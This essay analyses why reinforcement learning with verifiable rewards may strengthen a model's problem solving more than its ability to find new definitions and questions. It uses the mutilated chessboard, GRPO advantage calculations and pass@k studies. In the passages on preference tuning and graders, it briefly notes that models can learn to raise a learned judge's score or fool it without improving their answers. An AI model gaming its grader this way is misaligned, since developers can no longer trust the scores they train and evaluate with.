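# Why training on verifiable rewards favors solving stated problems over reformulating them

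## What counts as a stated problem, a reformulation and a checkable reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model by having a program check its answers and making accepted answers more likely. Developers have relied on it since late 2024 to produce models that reason at length, mostly in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. Mathematicians and scientists also advance their subjects by finding better definitions and better questions, but there is no such check for these. RLVR may therefore improve a model's ability to solve stated problems faster than its ability to reformulate them. The mutilated chessboard, a puzzle that the philosopher Max Black published in 1946, illustrates both abilities.

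Removing two diagonally opposite corners from a chessboard leaves 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, cover them all? One way to find out is to place dominoes one at a time, taking some back whenever a square has no free neighbour, until a covering is found or the possibilities run out. Looking at the colours of the squares makes this search unnecessary. Each domino covers one black square and one white, so 31 dominoes cover 31 of each. But the missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so no covering exists.

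A stated problem is a question with fixed terms and a settled test for what counts as an answer. Someone who searches through placements is solving a problem of this kind. A reformulation is a change in the representation, the definitions or the question itself that makes a matter easier to answer or understand, such as bringing in the colours.

The puzzle has a long history in computer science because the second step is so hard for programs. *A Tough Nut for Proof Procedures* (McCarthy, 1964) shows that the impossibility is easy to state in first-order predicate calculus, the standard logical language of "for every" and "there is", but that the usual counting argument does not readily translate into it. McCarthy conjectured that the problem would be very difficult for automatic provers. *Creative Solutions to Problems* (McCarthy, 1999) explains why the argument is hard to translate. His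 elementary formalization has symbols for rows, columns and the direction in which a domino lies, but it has no symbols for colour and no way to express how many squares have a given property, so the counting argument cannot be written in it.

Search still works on a board this small. One program that McCarthy describes used 256 true-or-false variables, one for each square and each direction in which a domino might project from it. It took 80.3 seconds at first, and 5.3 seconds on a faster machine from the late 1990s. But with resolution, a basic rule for combining logical clauses, the length of a proof grows exponentially with the size of the board, while the same short colouring argument works for every board with an even number of rows and columns.

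The line between solving and reformulating is less clear. McCarthy calls a solution creative if it involves concepts absent from the statement of the problem and from the general knowledge surrounding it, and he warns against equating this with difficulty. The definition depends on the problem's wording. A "chessboard" already has colours, and he concedes that an 8 × 8 array might make a purer puzzle. It also depends on the solver's knowledge, because a person or a model that has read the colouring proof can recall it without reformulating anything. People often fail to use the colours even when they can see them. *Insight into the ten-penny problem*, a psychological study, cites an experiment in which Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon made the board's crucial features more salient and more people solved the problem.

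Shmuel Winograd of IBM offered another proof, which he called non-creative because it doesn't use colours. The top row has seven squares, so an odd number of dominoes must project from it into the second row. That leaves an odd number of squares in the second row, so an odd number must also project into the third, and the same holds at all seven boundaries between rows. Seven odd numbers add up to an odd number of vertical dominoes. The same reasoning makes the number of horizontal dominoes odd, so the total is even, but covering the board takes 31 dominoes. McCarthy judged this proof creative because it too rests on an idea that the problem statement does not contain. He and Winograd had the whole proof in front of them and still classified it differently, which suggests that it would be hard to have a program do the classifying.

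### Three kinds of reformulation

Colouring the board introduces a new representation within one solution. The question stays the same, and the representation is no longer needed once the answer is found.

A new definition that serves many problems is different from a reformulation. *The Second Machine Turn* (Asvin G., 2025), an essay on machines and mathematical concepts, gives the function as an example. Medieval astronomers computed planetary positions, Renaissance engineers computed trajectories and the pioneers of calculus found tangent lines. They all used rules that turn an input into an output, but none of them had a name for such a rule. Once mathematicians had the name, they could study how functions in general compose, invert and restrict, and apply what they learned wherever functions occur. Most of the problems that made the function worth defining did not exist when mathematicians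 defined it. From here on, "concept" means a named idea or definition that people can reuse in stating and solving many problems.

The remaining kind of reformulation replaces the question with a better one. Researchers in artificial intelligence wanted to know how to build a creative program. McCarthy thought that goal would stay distant until someone had a suitable new idea, so he asked when a *solution* is creative, relative to the terms in which the problem was posed. He could work on this question formula by formula. When he wrote the colouring proof in set theory, he identified the definition of colour as a creative step that does not yet give the solution. The key step was the claim that any set of non-overlapping dominoes covers equally many squares of each colour. One may object that he dropped the interesting part, which is how anyone comes up with the idea. The old question gives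 no way to settle whether the new one is an improvement.

### What a verifier needs in advance

A verifier is a procedure that accepts or rejects an answer. *RLVE* (2025), a paper on building large numbers of training tasks, defines a checkable task as a question template, a program that generates specific problems to fill it, and a verifier. In its example, the model must sort a list of numbers in ascending order. Both the list and the verifier exist before the model starts answering.

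The simplest verifier compares answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, Lambert gives the example of asking a model for the sum of all primes below 20. The model writes out its working and puts its final answer in a box. A short program then compares the boxed answer with 77. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise, regardless of how the model reached its answer. Somebody has to work out the reference answer beforehand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that answer matching is also brittle, because a model may solve the problem but write the result in a form that the program does not recognize. Developers therefore often add symbolic simplification, so that two ways of writing the same quantity count as equal.

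For code, the usual verifier is a set of unit tests, small programs that run the submitted code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with known values. Lambert gives the example of a function that should return the *n*th Fibonacci number, with tests for the inputs 0, 1 and 10, whose correct outputs are 0, 1 and 55. Often the code earns the reward only if every test passes, though some developers give partial credit. Many different programs can pass, so the tests don't require a reference solution. But someone has to write them, and they cover only what that person thought of. A function that returns 0 for 0, 1 for 1 and 55 for everything else passes all three tests but is wrong for every other input.

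Verifiable rewards can fail by accepting an incorrect answer or by rejecting a correct one, as in the formatting problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says the first is the only way they can fail. Both are errors about a fact, such as whether the code computes Fibonacci numbers, and a better test would correct them.

Proof checkers go furthest towards removing such errors. Lean, the best known in current work on AI and mathematics, is a language for writing definitions, statements and proofs, together with a program that checks each step by fixed rules. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) calls its compiler the "supreme verifier" for mathematics. Related checkers are used with satisfiability solvers, programs that search for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. In *Apply All, Prove Once*, Bryant, Battleman and Heule (2026) recall that early developers found bugs in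 their solvers well after deployment, because a solver that reported "unsatisfiable" gave almost no other output to examine. Since 2016 the main track of the field's annual competition has required a proof. A typical proof step adds a clause, which the checker accepts if setting it to false leads to a contradiction. If the whole proof passes a sound checker, the result is correct even if the solver has bugs.

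A proof checker needs a formal statement of the thing to prove in advance. It cannot check whether that statement captures what its writer meant, or whether a definition is any good. For example, suppose the rows and columns of the chessboard are numbered from 0 to 7. McCarthy defines the colour of a square as the remainder when the sum of its row and column numbers is divided by 2, which leads to the count of 32 against 30. We could instead define the *stripe* of a square as the remainder when its row number alone is divided by 2. The missing corners lie in different stripes, so 31 squares of each kind remain, and this count doesn't show whether dominoes can cover the board. Lean accepts both definitions because they are well formed.

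Satisfiability proofs allow the same freedom. Bryant and colleagues work with a proof format called DRAT, which lets a proof introduce variables that are not in the original formula. The checker verifies that the new variables keep the reasoning sound, but it does not check whether they help. For the mutilated chessboard problem, they make short resolution proofs possible, while every resolution proof without them is exponentially long.

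A new definition has no reference answer, because it doesn't answer a question anyone asked. It has no test suite, since the problems it should help with may lie in other fields or in the future. A formal statement is of little use either, because a definition is not a claim that could be true or false. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) similarly contrasts a proof, which is either correct or incorrect, with a new framework, which has no such finality. A good framework keeps turning up in different branches of mathematics, and other mathematicians use it in their own work. This serves as a kind of test, but it takes years and a community of mathematicians.

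### Learning from a score

In reinforcement learning, a learner tries something, receives a numerical score for the attempt, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Nobody has to show it the right way to act. For example, a program can learn a board game from wins and losses alone.

A language model's behaviour is writing. It produces text in small pieces, using billions of internal numbers to assign a probability to every possible next piece. Because the model draws each piece partly by chance, it can answer the same question many times and write something different each time. Each complete response is an attempt, also called a rollout. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the sum of the primes and five give 77 as the final answer. The training procedure then adjusts the internal numbers slightly to make responses like those five more likely. It does the same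 for many other questions, then starts again with the altered model. Lambert reports that developers may train on the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times, and that behaviour that worked only occasionally in the original model can become reliable.

RLVR usually follows two other stages of training. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of such training runs, compares the three. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates examples. In preference tuning, its responses are scored by a learned judge, which is another model trained on people's choices between responses. In RLVR, a program gives the score. Developers use a learned judge because a request such as "explain opportunity cost" has no single correct reply, but a model can learn to get higher scores from the judge without writing better explanations. Lambert, who belonged to the team that coined the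 term RLVR, recalls that they nearly called the method "reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards". The final name is more accurate, because a check can exist where no single true answer does, as with unit tests.

If a model in training is given the mutilated chessboard problem, with "no" as the reference answer, an attempt that colours the squares gets a reward of 1, as does one that grinds through placements or makes a lucky guess. If colouring leads to correct answers more often than the alternatives, attempts that use it will become more common, so RLVR can strengthen a new representation inside a solution even though nobody asked for one. RLVR gives less support to a definition that serves many problems, because the reward comes at the end of the attempt at this one problem and doesn't depend on whether the definition helps with the next. A model that replaces the question fares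 worst. It might instead work out which pairs of squares can be removed from a chessboard so that dominoes still cover the rest. Ralph Gomory proved that any two squares of opposite colours will do. Although this result is more interesting, the model gets no reward unless it also gives "no" as its final answer.

The mechanism alone does not show whether this makes the abilities of trained models lopsided. Lambert notes that models trained with RLVR also improve on questions they have never seen and in some domains outside their training, so their skill at reformulating might improve too. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes an opposing effect, in which a model rewarded for correctness may settle on safe, long-winded proofs that resemble known ones, because a shorter, cleverer proof is riskier to attempt and earns no extra reward. Both effects are plausible, and only a test that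 scores solving and reformulating separately could show which is larger.

The other question is whether a different reward could replace the missing check. The same lectures hold that deep insight and theoretical taste cannot be reduced to clear rules, and that a reward for unusual proofs might end up favoring wrong or bloated ones. But a reward does not have to capture taste completely to be useful. Developers could reward a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what they want. There are four main candidate proxies for how good a concept is: how much it helps with other problems, how much it shortens existing statements and proofs, whether it unites previously separate results, and what experts think of it. Each can be measured at least roughly, but it is much less clear that a model trained to raise one of these numbers would produce better concepts, and not just concepts that score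 well.

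## Working out what a correct-answer reward pays for

The aim of RLVR fits on one line, which Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, write in this form:

J(θ) = E[r(o, a)]

θ stands for the model's parameters, o for its response to a question, a for the reference answer, and r(o, a) for the verifier's score. E is the average over the training questions and the responses the model might write to them. When a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, J is the chance that the model correctly answers a training question picked at random.

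The formula treats every question separately. In general, a reinforcement learner takes a series of actions and tries to maximize the sum of the rewards that follow, usually with later rewards counting for less. Liu, Shi and Sun explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* that many methods for language models simplify this by treating prompts as independent and counting only the reward for the response to the current one. They describe training on human preferences, but the RLVR formula makes the same simplification. If a definition in one response makes the next ten questions easier, the reward for that response doesn't include the benefit.

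### From scores to changes in the model

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common procedure for raising J, compares several attempts at the same question:

1. The model writes a group of G attempts. Huang and colleagues use groups of eight.
2. The verifier gives each attempt a score of 0 or 1.
3. The procedure subtracts the group's mean score from each score, which leaves correct attempts with positive numbers and incorrect ones with negative numbers.
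4. It divides these numbers by the standard deviation of the group's scores, a measure of how much they vary. The result is the attempt's *advantage*.
5. It changes θ slightly, so that the text of attempts with a positive advantage becomes more likely and the text of attempts with a negative advantage becomes less likely. A larger advantage means a larger change.

If a share p of the group is correct, the mean is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Each correct attempt then has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), and each incorrect one has −√(p/(1 − p)). In the earlier example, five of eight attempts at the sum of the primes below 20 were right. Each of those five gets an advantage of 0.77, and each of the other three gets −1.29. Other groups of eight work out as follows:

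| Correct attempts | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each incorrect attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the advantages in a group always add up to zero, so GRPO moves probability from some attempts to others. An attempt counts for more when its result is unusual. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) notes that each attempt's weight depends on the mix of right and wrong attempts in its group, and that a single attempt can get a disproportionately large weight. This helps a rare good idea, but it helps a lucky guess just as much. If only one attempt at the chessboard problem is correct, it gets seven times the weight of each failure, whether it coloured the squares or guessed. The division in step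 4 makes the advantage of a rare success grow without limit as p approaches zero. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) leaves that division out.

GRPO gives the same advantage to every token, or small piece of text, in an attempt. If the model introduces an excellent definition but then gets the answer wrong through an arithmetic slip, training makes the definition less likely along with the slip. Training also makes a pointless definition more likely when the attempt containing it reaches the right answer. These errors tend to average out over many attempts, leaving only the definition's effect on the chance of answering that particular question correctly.

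The full formula in Huang and colleagues also limits how far one update can move the model, and subtracts a penalty when the model drifts away from a reference model. The penalty further discourages unfamiliar ideas, because it grows when the model becomes more likely to write text to which the reference model gives a low probability. The formula also averages over an attempt's length, so each token in a response twice as long gets half the push. If building a definition makes attempts longer, this weakens both the push towards successful attempts and the push away from failed ones.

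### When every attempt fails

Suppose all eight attempts are wrong. Every score and the mean are 0, so subtracting the mean leaves eight zeros. The standard deviation is also 0, so step 4 would divide zero by zero. *DRIFT* (2026) follows the convention of setting the advantage to zero in this case. The group then does not change the model, even if one attempt contained a promising definition and failed at the last line while the other seven were nonsense.

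The same thing happens when all eight are right, so GRPO learns mainly from problems of middling difficulty. If a model's success rate on a problem is p, the chance that a group of G attempts includes both right and wrong answers is 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ. *DRIFT* calculates that at least 83.2% of groups are mixed when p is between 0.2 and 0.8, a figure that corresponds to groups of eight. The share falls quickly outside that range. *Max Out GRPO Signal* calls the problems that a model almost never solves the "dead zone". On its set of hard problems, ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% even with sixteen attempts at each.

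Problems without a single correct attempt are common enough to matter. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) tracked their share across saved versions of its models and found a correlation of −0.86 between that share and performance. Weak models fail on more problems anyway, so the correlation doesn't show that groups of attempts with no correct answer held the models back.

Developers can avoid empty groups in several ways, which affect new ideas differently. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes DAPO, which detects groups with identical scores and resamples, so that every update uses mixed results. This saves computation, but problems the model keeps failing stay out of the updates, and these are likely to include the problems that need a new idea.

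*Max Out GRPO Signal* keeps the hard problems and gives the model the beginning of a reference solution. A controller lengthens or shortens this opening until the success rate is near a chosen target. For the chessboard, a reference solution would probably introduce the colours in its first lines, so the model would earn its reward for counting 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. The model might learn to write the opening itself as the controller shortens it, but the idea of using the colours would still have come from the reference solution.

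A third remedy, from *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026), changes the comparison in step 3 by measuring each score against a fixed number instead of the group mean. Eight failures then produce eight negative advantages, which make the model less likely to repeat what it has just tried but don't indicate what it should try instead. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, this raised accuracy from 28.4% to 73.8% with groups of four. The gap was much smaller with groups of eight, 85.8% against 81.7%.

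So under some versions of the method, the model can learn something even when every attempt fails. But the fixed number probably helps little on problems that need a rare idea. The paper proves that updates from all-failed groups reduce (1 − p)ᴳ, the chance that every attempt fails. How fast this chance can fall depends on how much a small change in θ changes p, which is very little when every correct response has a tiny probability.

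### What each kind of reformulation earns

Training reinforces a new representation inside a solution, such as the colouring, if it raises the success rate on the question at hand. The same rule can work against a definition that is useful across many problems. Suppose a model can attack a problem directly and succeed 50% of the time, or first build a definition and succeed 40% of the time, because there is more to get wrong. Once built, the definition adds 0.1 expected solutions on each of 20 later problems. The reward depends only on the current problem, so it favors the direct route, 0.5 to 0.4. With the later problems included, the direct route yields 0.5 expected solutions and the definition yields 0.4 + 20 × 0.1 = 2.4.

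If the model starts by choosing each route half the time, 45% of its attempts succeed. Direct attempts score 0.05 above that on average, and attempts that build the definition score 0.05 below it. Luck will often hide such a small gap in one group of eight, but the direct route scores higher on average in every round, so training gradually moves the model towards it. Building the definition would be the better choice if its later help exceeded 0.1 in total, or 0.005 per problem, but the reward doesn't count that help, however large it is.

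This example assumes that the two success rates stay fixed. In practice, the model may get better at building the definition, and the reward will favour that route if its success rate rises above 50%. But the model builds the definition less often with each round, so it gets less practice at doing so.

The example also leaves out the case where the 20 later problems are in the training set. Training on every problem changes the same parameters, so a definition the model has learned to write for one problem can appear in its attempts at another, where it is rewarded if it helps. But each attempt starts without the text of earlier ones. If the model has to build the definition again each time, and doing so lowers its chance of success by 0.1 as before, this exactly cancels the gain of 0.1. If it can instead recall the definition with little loss, attempts that use the definition succeed more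 often, and training makes the model use it on more problems.

RLVR can reward a short definition that saves more work within an attempt than it takes to introduce. The objection is therefore only that RLVR gives no support to a theory that takes a hundred pages to set up and then makes a thousand problems slightly easier, since no single attempt saves enough work to make up for the setup.

The advantages also measure how strongly GRPO penalizes replacing the question. Suppose seven of eight attempts at the chessboard problem answer "no", and the eighth proves Gomory's theorem about removing squares of opposite colours without returning to the original board. The eighth attempt's advantage is −2.65, the largest penalty possible in a group of eight. The easier the stated problem is for the model, the larger this penalty is. A model can still ask other questions along the way without being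 penalized. If it first settles a four-by-four board and uses the result to answer the original problem correctly, it earns the ordinary reward for a correct answer.

Thane Ruthenis made an early version of this case in a comment on LessWrong in early 2025, when reasoning models were only a few months old. Someone had suggested that reinforcement learning should work best in mathematics because the reward signal is clear. Ruthenis replied that a program can verify a proof or check that two expressions are equivalent, but that a human has posed the expressions. He then asked what ground-truth signal there could be for whether a framework such as Bayesian probability or category theory is "genuinely practically useful".

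He still expected three benefits from such models: mathematicians would get faster feedback on their conjectures, models might solve famous open problems, and the proofs might hint at new mathematical paradigms. He thought the second was very speculative and the third depended on it. His doubts about solving were a forecast that later results can overturn. His question about frameworks is separate, because even if a model could solve every problem it is given, there would still be no signal for which frameworks are useful. The main reply to his argument is already present in his third benefit, since a solution to a hard enough problem may bring a new concept with it.

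### Whether hard problems force new concepts

Mathematicians often find new concepts by working on problems that existing concepts haven't solved. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist known for introducing new kinds of mathematical objects, has said that one can't find the right definitions by pure thought and has to find problems where progress requires a new concept. If so, a model trained on hard enough problems must form new concepts to get any reward, so training doesn't need to reward the concepts themselves.

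The arithmetic partly supports this reply. If we change the example so that the direct route never works, the model reformulates in 5% of its attempts and a tenth of those succeed, so one attempt in 200 earns a reward. A group of eight attempts that contains a success nearly always contains only one. That success gets an advantage of 2.65, and the seven failures, most of them direct attempts, get −0.38 each. The update therefore moves the model towards reformulating.

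But a group of eight contains a success only about 4% of the time (1 − 0.995⁸), and the other 96% of groups change nothing. Whether this matters depends on how often the model returns to the problem. Lambert's textbook chapter *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* describes training as a light search over behaviours. With a hundred passes over the same problem, the model makes 800 attempts, and the chance of at least one success is 98%. If the model reformulates only once in a thousand attempts, and one in a thousand of those reformulations succeeds, the chance in 800 attempts is below 0.1%. So the reply works only for ideas that the model already has now and then.

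Lambert's history of the method is consistent with this. Training for reasoning became workable only with the leading models from about 2024 onwards, which suggests that a model needs a certain ability before it succeeds often enough for training to reinforce its successes. The threshold will differ from concept to concept. A model that has read thousands of colouring arguments will soon try one on a new puzzle, but it is less likely to try a concept that appears nowhere in its training text.

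Training can also make unusual starts rarer. Huang and colleagues examined words such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps", which often open a new line of reasoning. They found that standard GRPO suppressed these words where the model had used them with low probability, which they attribute to excessive penalties. Rewarding randomness in general made the model's performance collapse sooner, because it also promoted words unrelated to the mathematics. Their method protects unlikely words in failed attempts, unless the words look like noise. With it, a 14-billion-parameter model averaged 60.17% on five mathematics benchmarks, 2.66 points above earlier methods. A model that stops changing direction will not find many new representations, but this is only indirect evidence about reformulation, because a word like "perhaps" isn't a concept.

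Rarity aside, the reply needs problems that can't be solved without reformulating them. The chessboard shows how hard that is to guarantee. Its answer is "yes" or "no", so a model that guesses will often be right, and a program can search the full board in seconds. Using a larger board or asking for a proof rules out these methods. For most research problems, nobody knows in advance which methods will work. A model with plenty of computation may find a long case-by-case solution where a person would have had to look for an idea, and it gets the same reward.

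Even when a problem requires a new idea, the reward favours the smallest idea that solves it. Winograd's count of the dominoes that cross from row to row answers the chessboard question just as well as the colouring does, and so would a trick that works only for this board. Mathematicians looking for a concept care which of these they have found. They often rework a finished proof to find out why it worked, but an attempt in RLVR ends before that stage.

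Training on many related problems could make up for some of this. A varied training set favours general ideas, because an idea that solves a whole family of problems is rewarded on every one, while a trick that solves one board is rewarded only once. Developers could also arrange problems so that each requires only a small step beyond the last, which would keep success rates in the range where GRPO learns. This is probably the best case for the reply. But it makes the result depend on the choice of problems, and Scholze counts finding the right problems as part of the work. In RLVR, a developer or a program does that part before training starts.

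### How long an episode lasts

So far, each episode has been one attempt at one problem. In reinforcement learning, an episode is the stretch of work that ends with a reward, and it doesn't have to be short.

Suppose that one episode contains all 21 problems from the earlier example, and the model keeps its notes from one problem to the next. If the reward is the number of problems solved, building the definition earns 1.9 more on average than the direct route. The model can therefore learn to build the definition even though the verifier is the same as before. The definition still leads if later problems are discounted so that each counts for 90% as much as the one before it. The 20 later gains are then worth about 0.79 in total, which brings the definition to 1.19, against 0.5 for the direct route. The definition loses its lead only if each problem counts for half as much as the one before,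 or less.

It is harder to tell what helped in a longer episode, because the score is now a sum of 21 results, each partly due to luck. If the results are independent and vary equally, the variance of the sum is 21 times that of a single result. A definition that adds 1.9 to the score is still easy to detect. One that adds only 0.1 over the whole episode would take about 21 times as many episodes to detect as the same gain on a single problem. Since each episode is also 21 times as long, the model would have to write roughly 440 times as much text.

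Many projects also offer no reward for partial progress. A proof of a major theorem may need dozens of steps and be judged only at the end. If a model gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes ten steps in about 11% of attempts, and a group of eight attempts contains a success about 60% of the time. With twenty steps, it succeeds in about 1% of attempts, and only 9% of groups contain a success. Longer episodes give a concept more time to prove useful, but they also leave more groups with no successful attempt to reinforce. Developers could reward intermediate results, such as each lemma that a proof checker accepts, but they would then have to decide which lemmas are worth proving, because a model can prove any number of useless ones.

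Developers already train models on longer tasks. Several of the model reports that Lambert lists from the second half of 2025 describe reinforcement learning on agentic tasks, in which a model takes many actions, often with tools, before it finishes. The December report on MiMo-V2-Flash, for example, describes such training on a large scale. This training can reward a concept that a model forms early in a task if the concept helps later in the same task. If the concept would mainly help with the next task, training still won't reward it for that help unless the model carries its notes over and the reward covers both tasks.

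In an interview for Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt names long tasks as the biggest obstacle to autonomous research in mathematics. He said that no model at the time could do any task that takes a person six months. He would not be surprised if models became capable of good mathematical research and software projects of that length at about the same time, and he sees nothing special about mathematics in this respect. If he is right, the apparent lack of reward for concepts may be largely due to a shortage of long training episodes. The calculations above suggest that longer episodes would help most with concepts that are useful often within a project. They would still not reward a concept for uses in other fields decades later, because no developer could run an episode that long.

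### Answers graded by a model

Developers can also reward answers that no program can check by having another model grade them, as in preference tuning.

Liu, Shi and Sun give the standard formula for learning such a grader from people's choices between two responses to the same prompt. The formula sets the chance that people prefer response A to response B at σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the grader's score and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. Once fitted to many choices, the grader can score new responses. Liu, Shi and Sun also list training on AI feedback, where the judgements come from a model instead of people, among the recent extensions of this approach.

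A grader of this kind could score a response that replaces the question higher than an answer key would. If people preferred a response that proved Gomory's theorem to one that only said "no", the grader would learn to score the proof higher. But the formula contains only differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt leaves those differences unchanged, so the scores give no common scale for judging whether one prompt was more worth asking than another.

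In August 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, described a learned grader as "just a vibe check" that measures what looks good to people, not whether a problem has been solved. He argued that developers can't train against such a grader for long because models learn to fool it. He added that nobody had yet convincingly shown reinforcement learning with actual rewards working at scale in an open domain, because winning is so hard to define there. That was before the reasoning models of late 2024, and training on checkable answers has since grown enormously. His point about graders applies where no check exists, as with a new definition.

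Replacing the verifier with a grader changes r in the formula at the start of this section, but the reward still covers one response to one prompt. In the example with 20 later problems, a grader that scores only how well the response solves the present problem would again score the direct route higher. To score the definition higher, the grader would have to predict from the text alone how much it will help later. A rough prediction would be enough, since the definition needs only 0.1 of credit for later help to match the direct route. But a grader that credits every plausible definition with 0.2 would also raise the score of a useless one from 0.4 to 0.6, above the 0.5 for solving the problem directly. The model would then learn to write definitions whether or not they help. To avoid relying on the prediction, a developer has to let the model attempt the later problems and count how many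 more it solves with the definition.

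## Testing whether training has made a model better at solving than at reformulating

Benchmarks in mathematics and programming consist of stated problems, because a benchmark needs answers that someone can score. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Solving Math Quiz*, note that existing benchmarks test reasoning models only on well-defined problems. They built a set of incomplete problems to test whether models ask for the missing information. *Ask-E* (2026), a paper on having models write questions, adds that success on existing problems is both the training signal and the measure of progress.

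Even if solving and reformulating had improved equally, published benchmark scores would still seem to show only better solving. Some of that progress may be in reformulating, because a model that learns to solve a tiling problem by colouring the chessboard gains the same point as one that learns to search faster.

A separate test for a second skill helps only if the two scores are comparable. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) compares solving problems with finding the first wrong step in a solution. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, GPT-5 solved about 97% but scored only 9.2% at locating errors. A model can clearly be good at one skill and poor at the other, but the size of the gap depends on how hard each test is. Gains are hard to compare for the same reason. Suppose training raises a solving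 score from 40% to 80% and a reformulating score from 5% to 15%. Solving has gained four times as many points, but its score has only doubled while the reformulating score has tripled.

A convincing experiment would test the same model before and after RLVR on both solving and reformulating, using a common scale. Published experiments mostly make the before-and-after comparison on stated problems and look for new ways of solving them. They give some evidence about whether training helps a model find new representations within a solution, but almost none about whether it helps the model form definitions that serve many problems or ask better questions.

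### Whether RLVR adds solutions or repeats them more reliably

A model's accuracy can rise because it solves problems it could never solve before, or because it more often solves problems it used to solve occasionally. Researchers distinguish the two with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts at a problem is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 counts a problem as solved if at least one of 256 attempts is correct.

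To estimate pass@k, researchers sample n attempts, count the c correct ones, and work out how often a random choice of k attempts would include a success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. If two of eight attempts are correct, pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 79%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this measure on models from several families, in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models were ahead at small k, but the models they started from caught up and overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a mathematics and science benchmark, the untrained 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves and followed its scores on competition problems:

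| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's accuracy on new problems, but the share it could solve in 256 attempts fell by 5 percentage points. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American school competition, the untrained model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and none of the other seven. On a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the untrained model had solved all but one of them.

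Yue and colleagues conclude that the solutions a model writes after RLVR are ones its base model could already produce. They also measured the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's responses, and it was as high as for many of the base model's own responses. They did this for only two problems, so the result adds little to the evidence from counting solved problems.

Even if the conclusion is right, RLVR may have improved reformulating. Suppose the untrained model colours the chessboard in one attempt out of 200 and solves the problem only in those attempts. Its pass@256 is already 72%. If training makes colouring succeed in half of all attempts, pass@1 rises from 0.5% to 50%. By the standard of Yue and colleagues the model has learned nothing new, yet its users would find that it now reformulates this problem routinely. A rise in pass@256 wouldn't show that reformulating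 had improved either, because more careful arithmetic can also make an unsolved problem solvable. Pass@k can show whether correct answers are new, but not which of them depended on a new representation.

### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Large values of k also give a model many chances to guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have about a 64% chance of including the right one, and a model's guesses are better than random.

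*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. Its measure, CoT-Pass@K, uses the formula for pass@k, but c now excludes correct answers with faulty reasoning. CoT stands for "chain of thought", the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Another language model judges this reasoning several times, and the paper reports results for three rules, which require at least one, most or all of the judgements to be favourable.

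They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with RLVR on 17,000 mathematics problems. On plain pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained one, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was larger for 2025, whose problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. It was smaller on two easier benchmarks and absent on Minerva, possibly because Minerva contains physics problems and free-form answers, while the RLVR training set had only whole-number answers.

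Plain pass@k is more reliable in programming, where a guess will rarely pass a set of unit tests. Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B beat the model it was trained from on most versions of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, even at large k. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite with other models, so the starting model and the details of training probably matter.

Guessing may not explain all of the disagreement in mathematics. Yue and colleagues checked the working by hand for the hardest problems each model solved. On GSM8K, the untrained model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were five of six and four of six. These samples are tiny and the AIME check used a smaller model, but they don't show the untrained model guessing more than the trained one. Wen and colleagues rely mainly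 on a model to judge the working. Such a judge can miss errors or reject sound but unusual working, and wrongly rejecting sound working would matter most for reformulations.

Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO, the training procedure that compares attempts within a group, can reward sound reasoning without checking it. Suppose a share s of attempts contain sound reasoning, which leads to a right answer with probability α, while unsound reasoning does so with probability β. The overall success rate is then p = sα + (1 − s)β. In a large group, the average advantage of sound reasoning is

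(α − p) / √(p(1 − p)), where α − p = (1 − s)(α − β).

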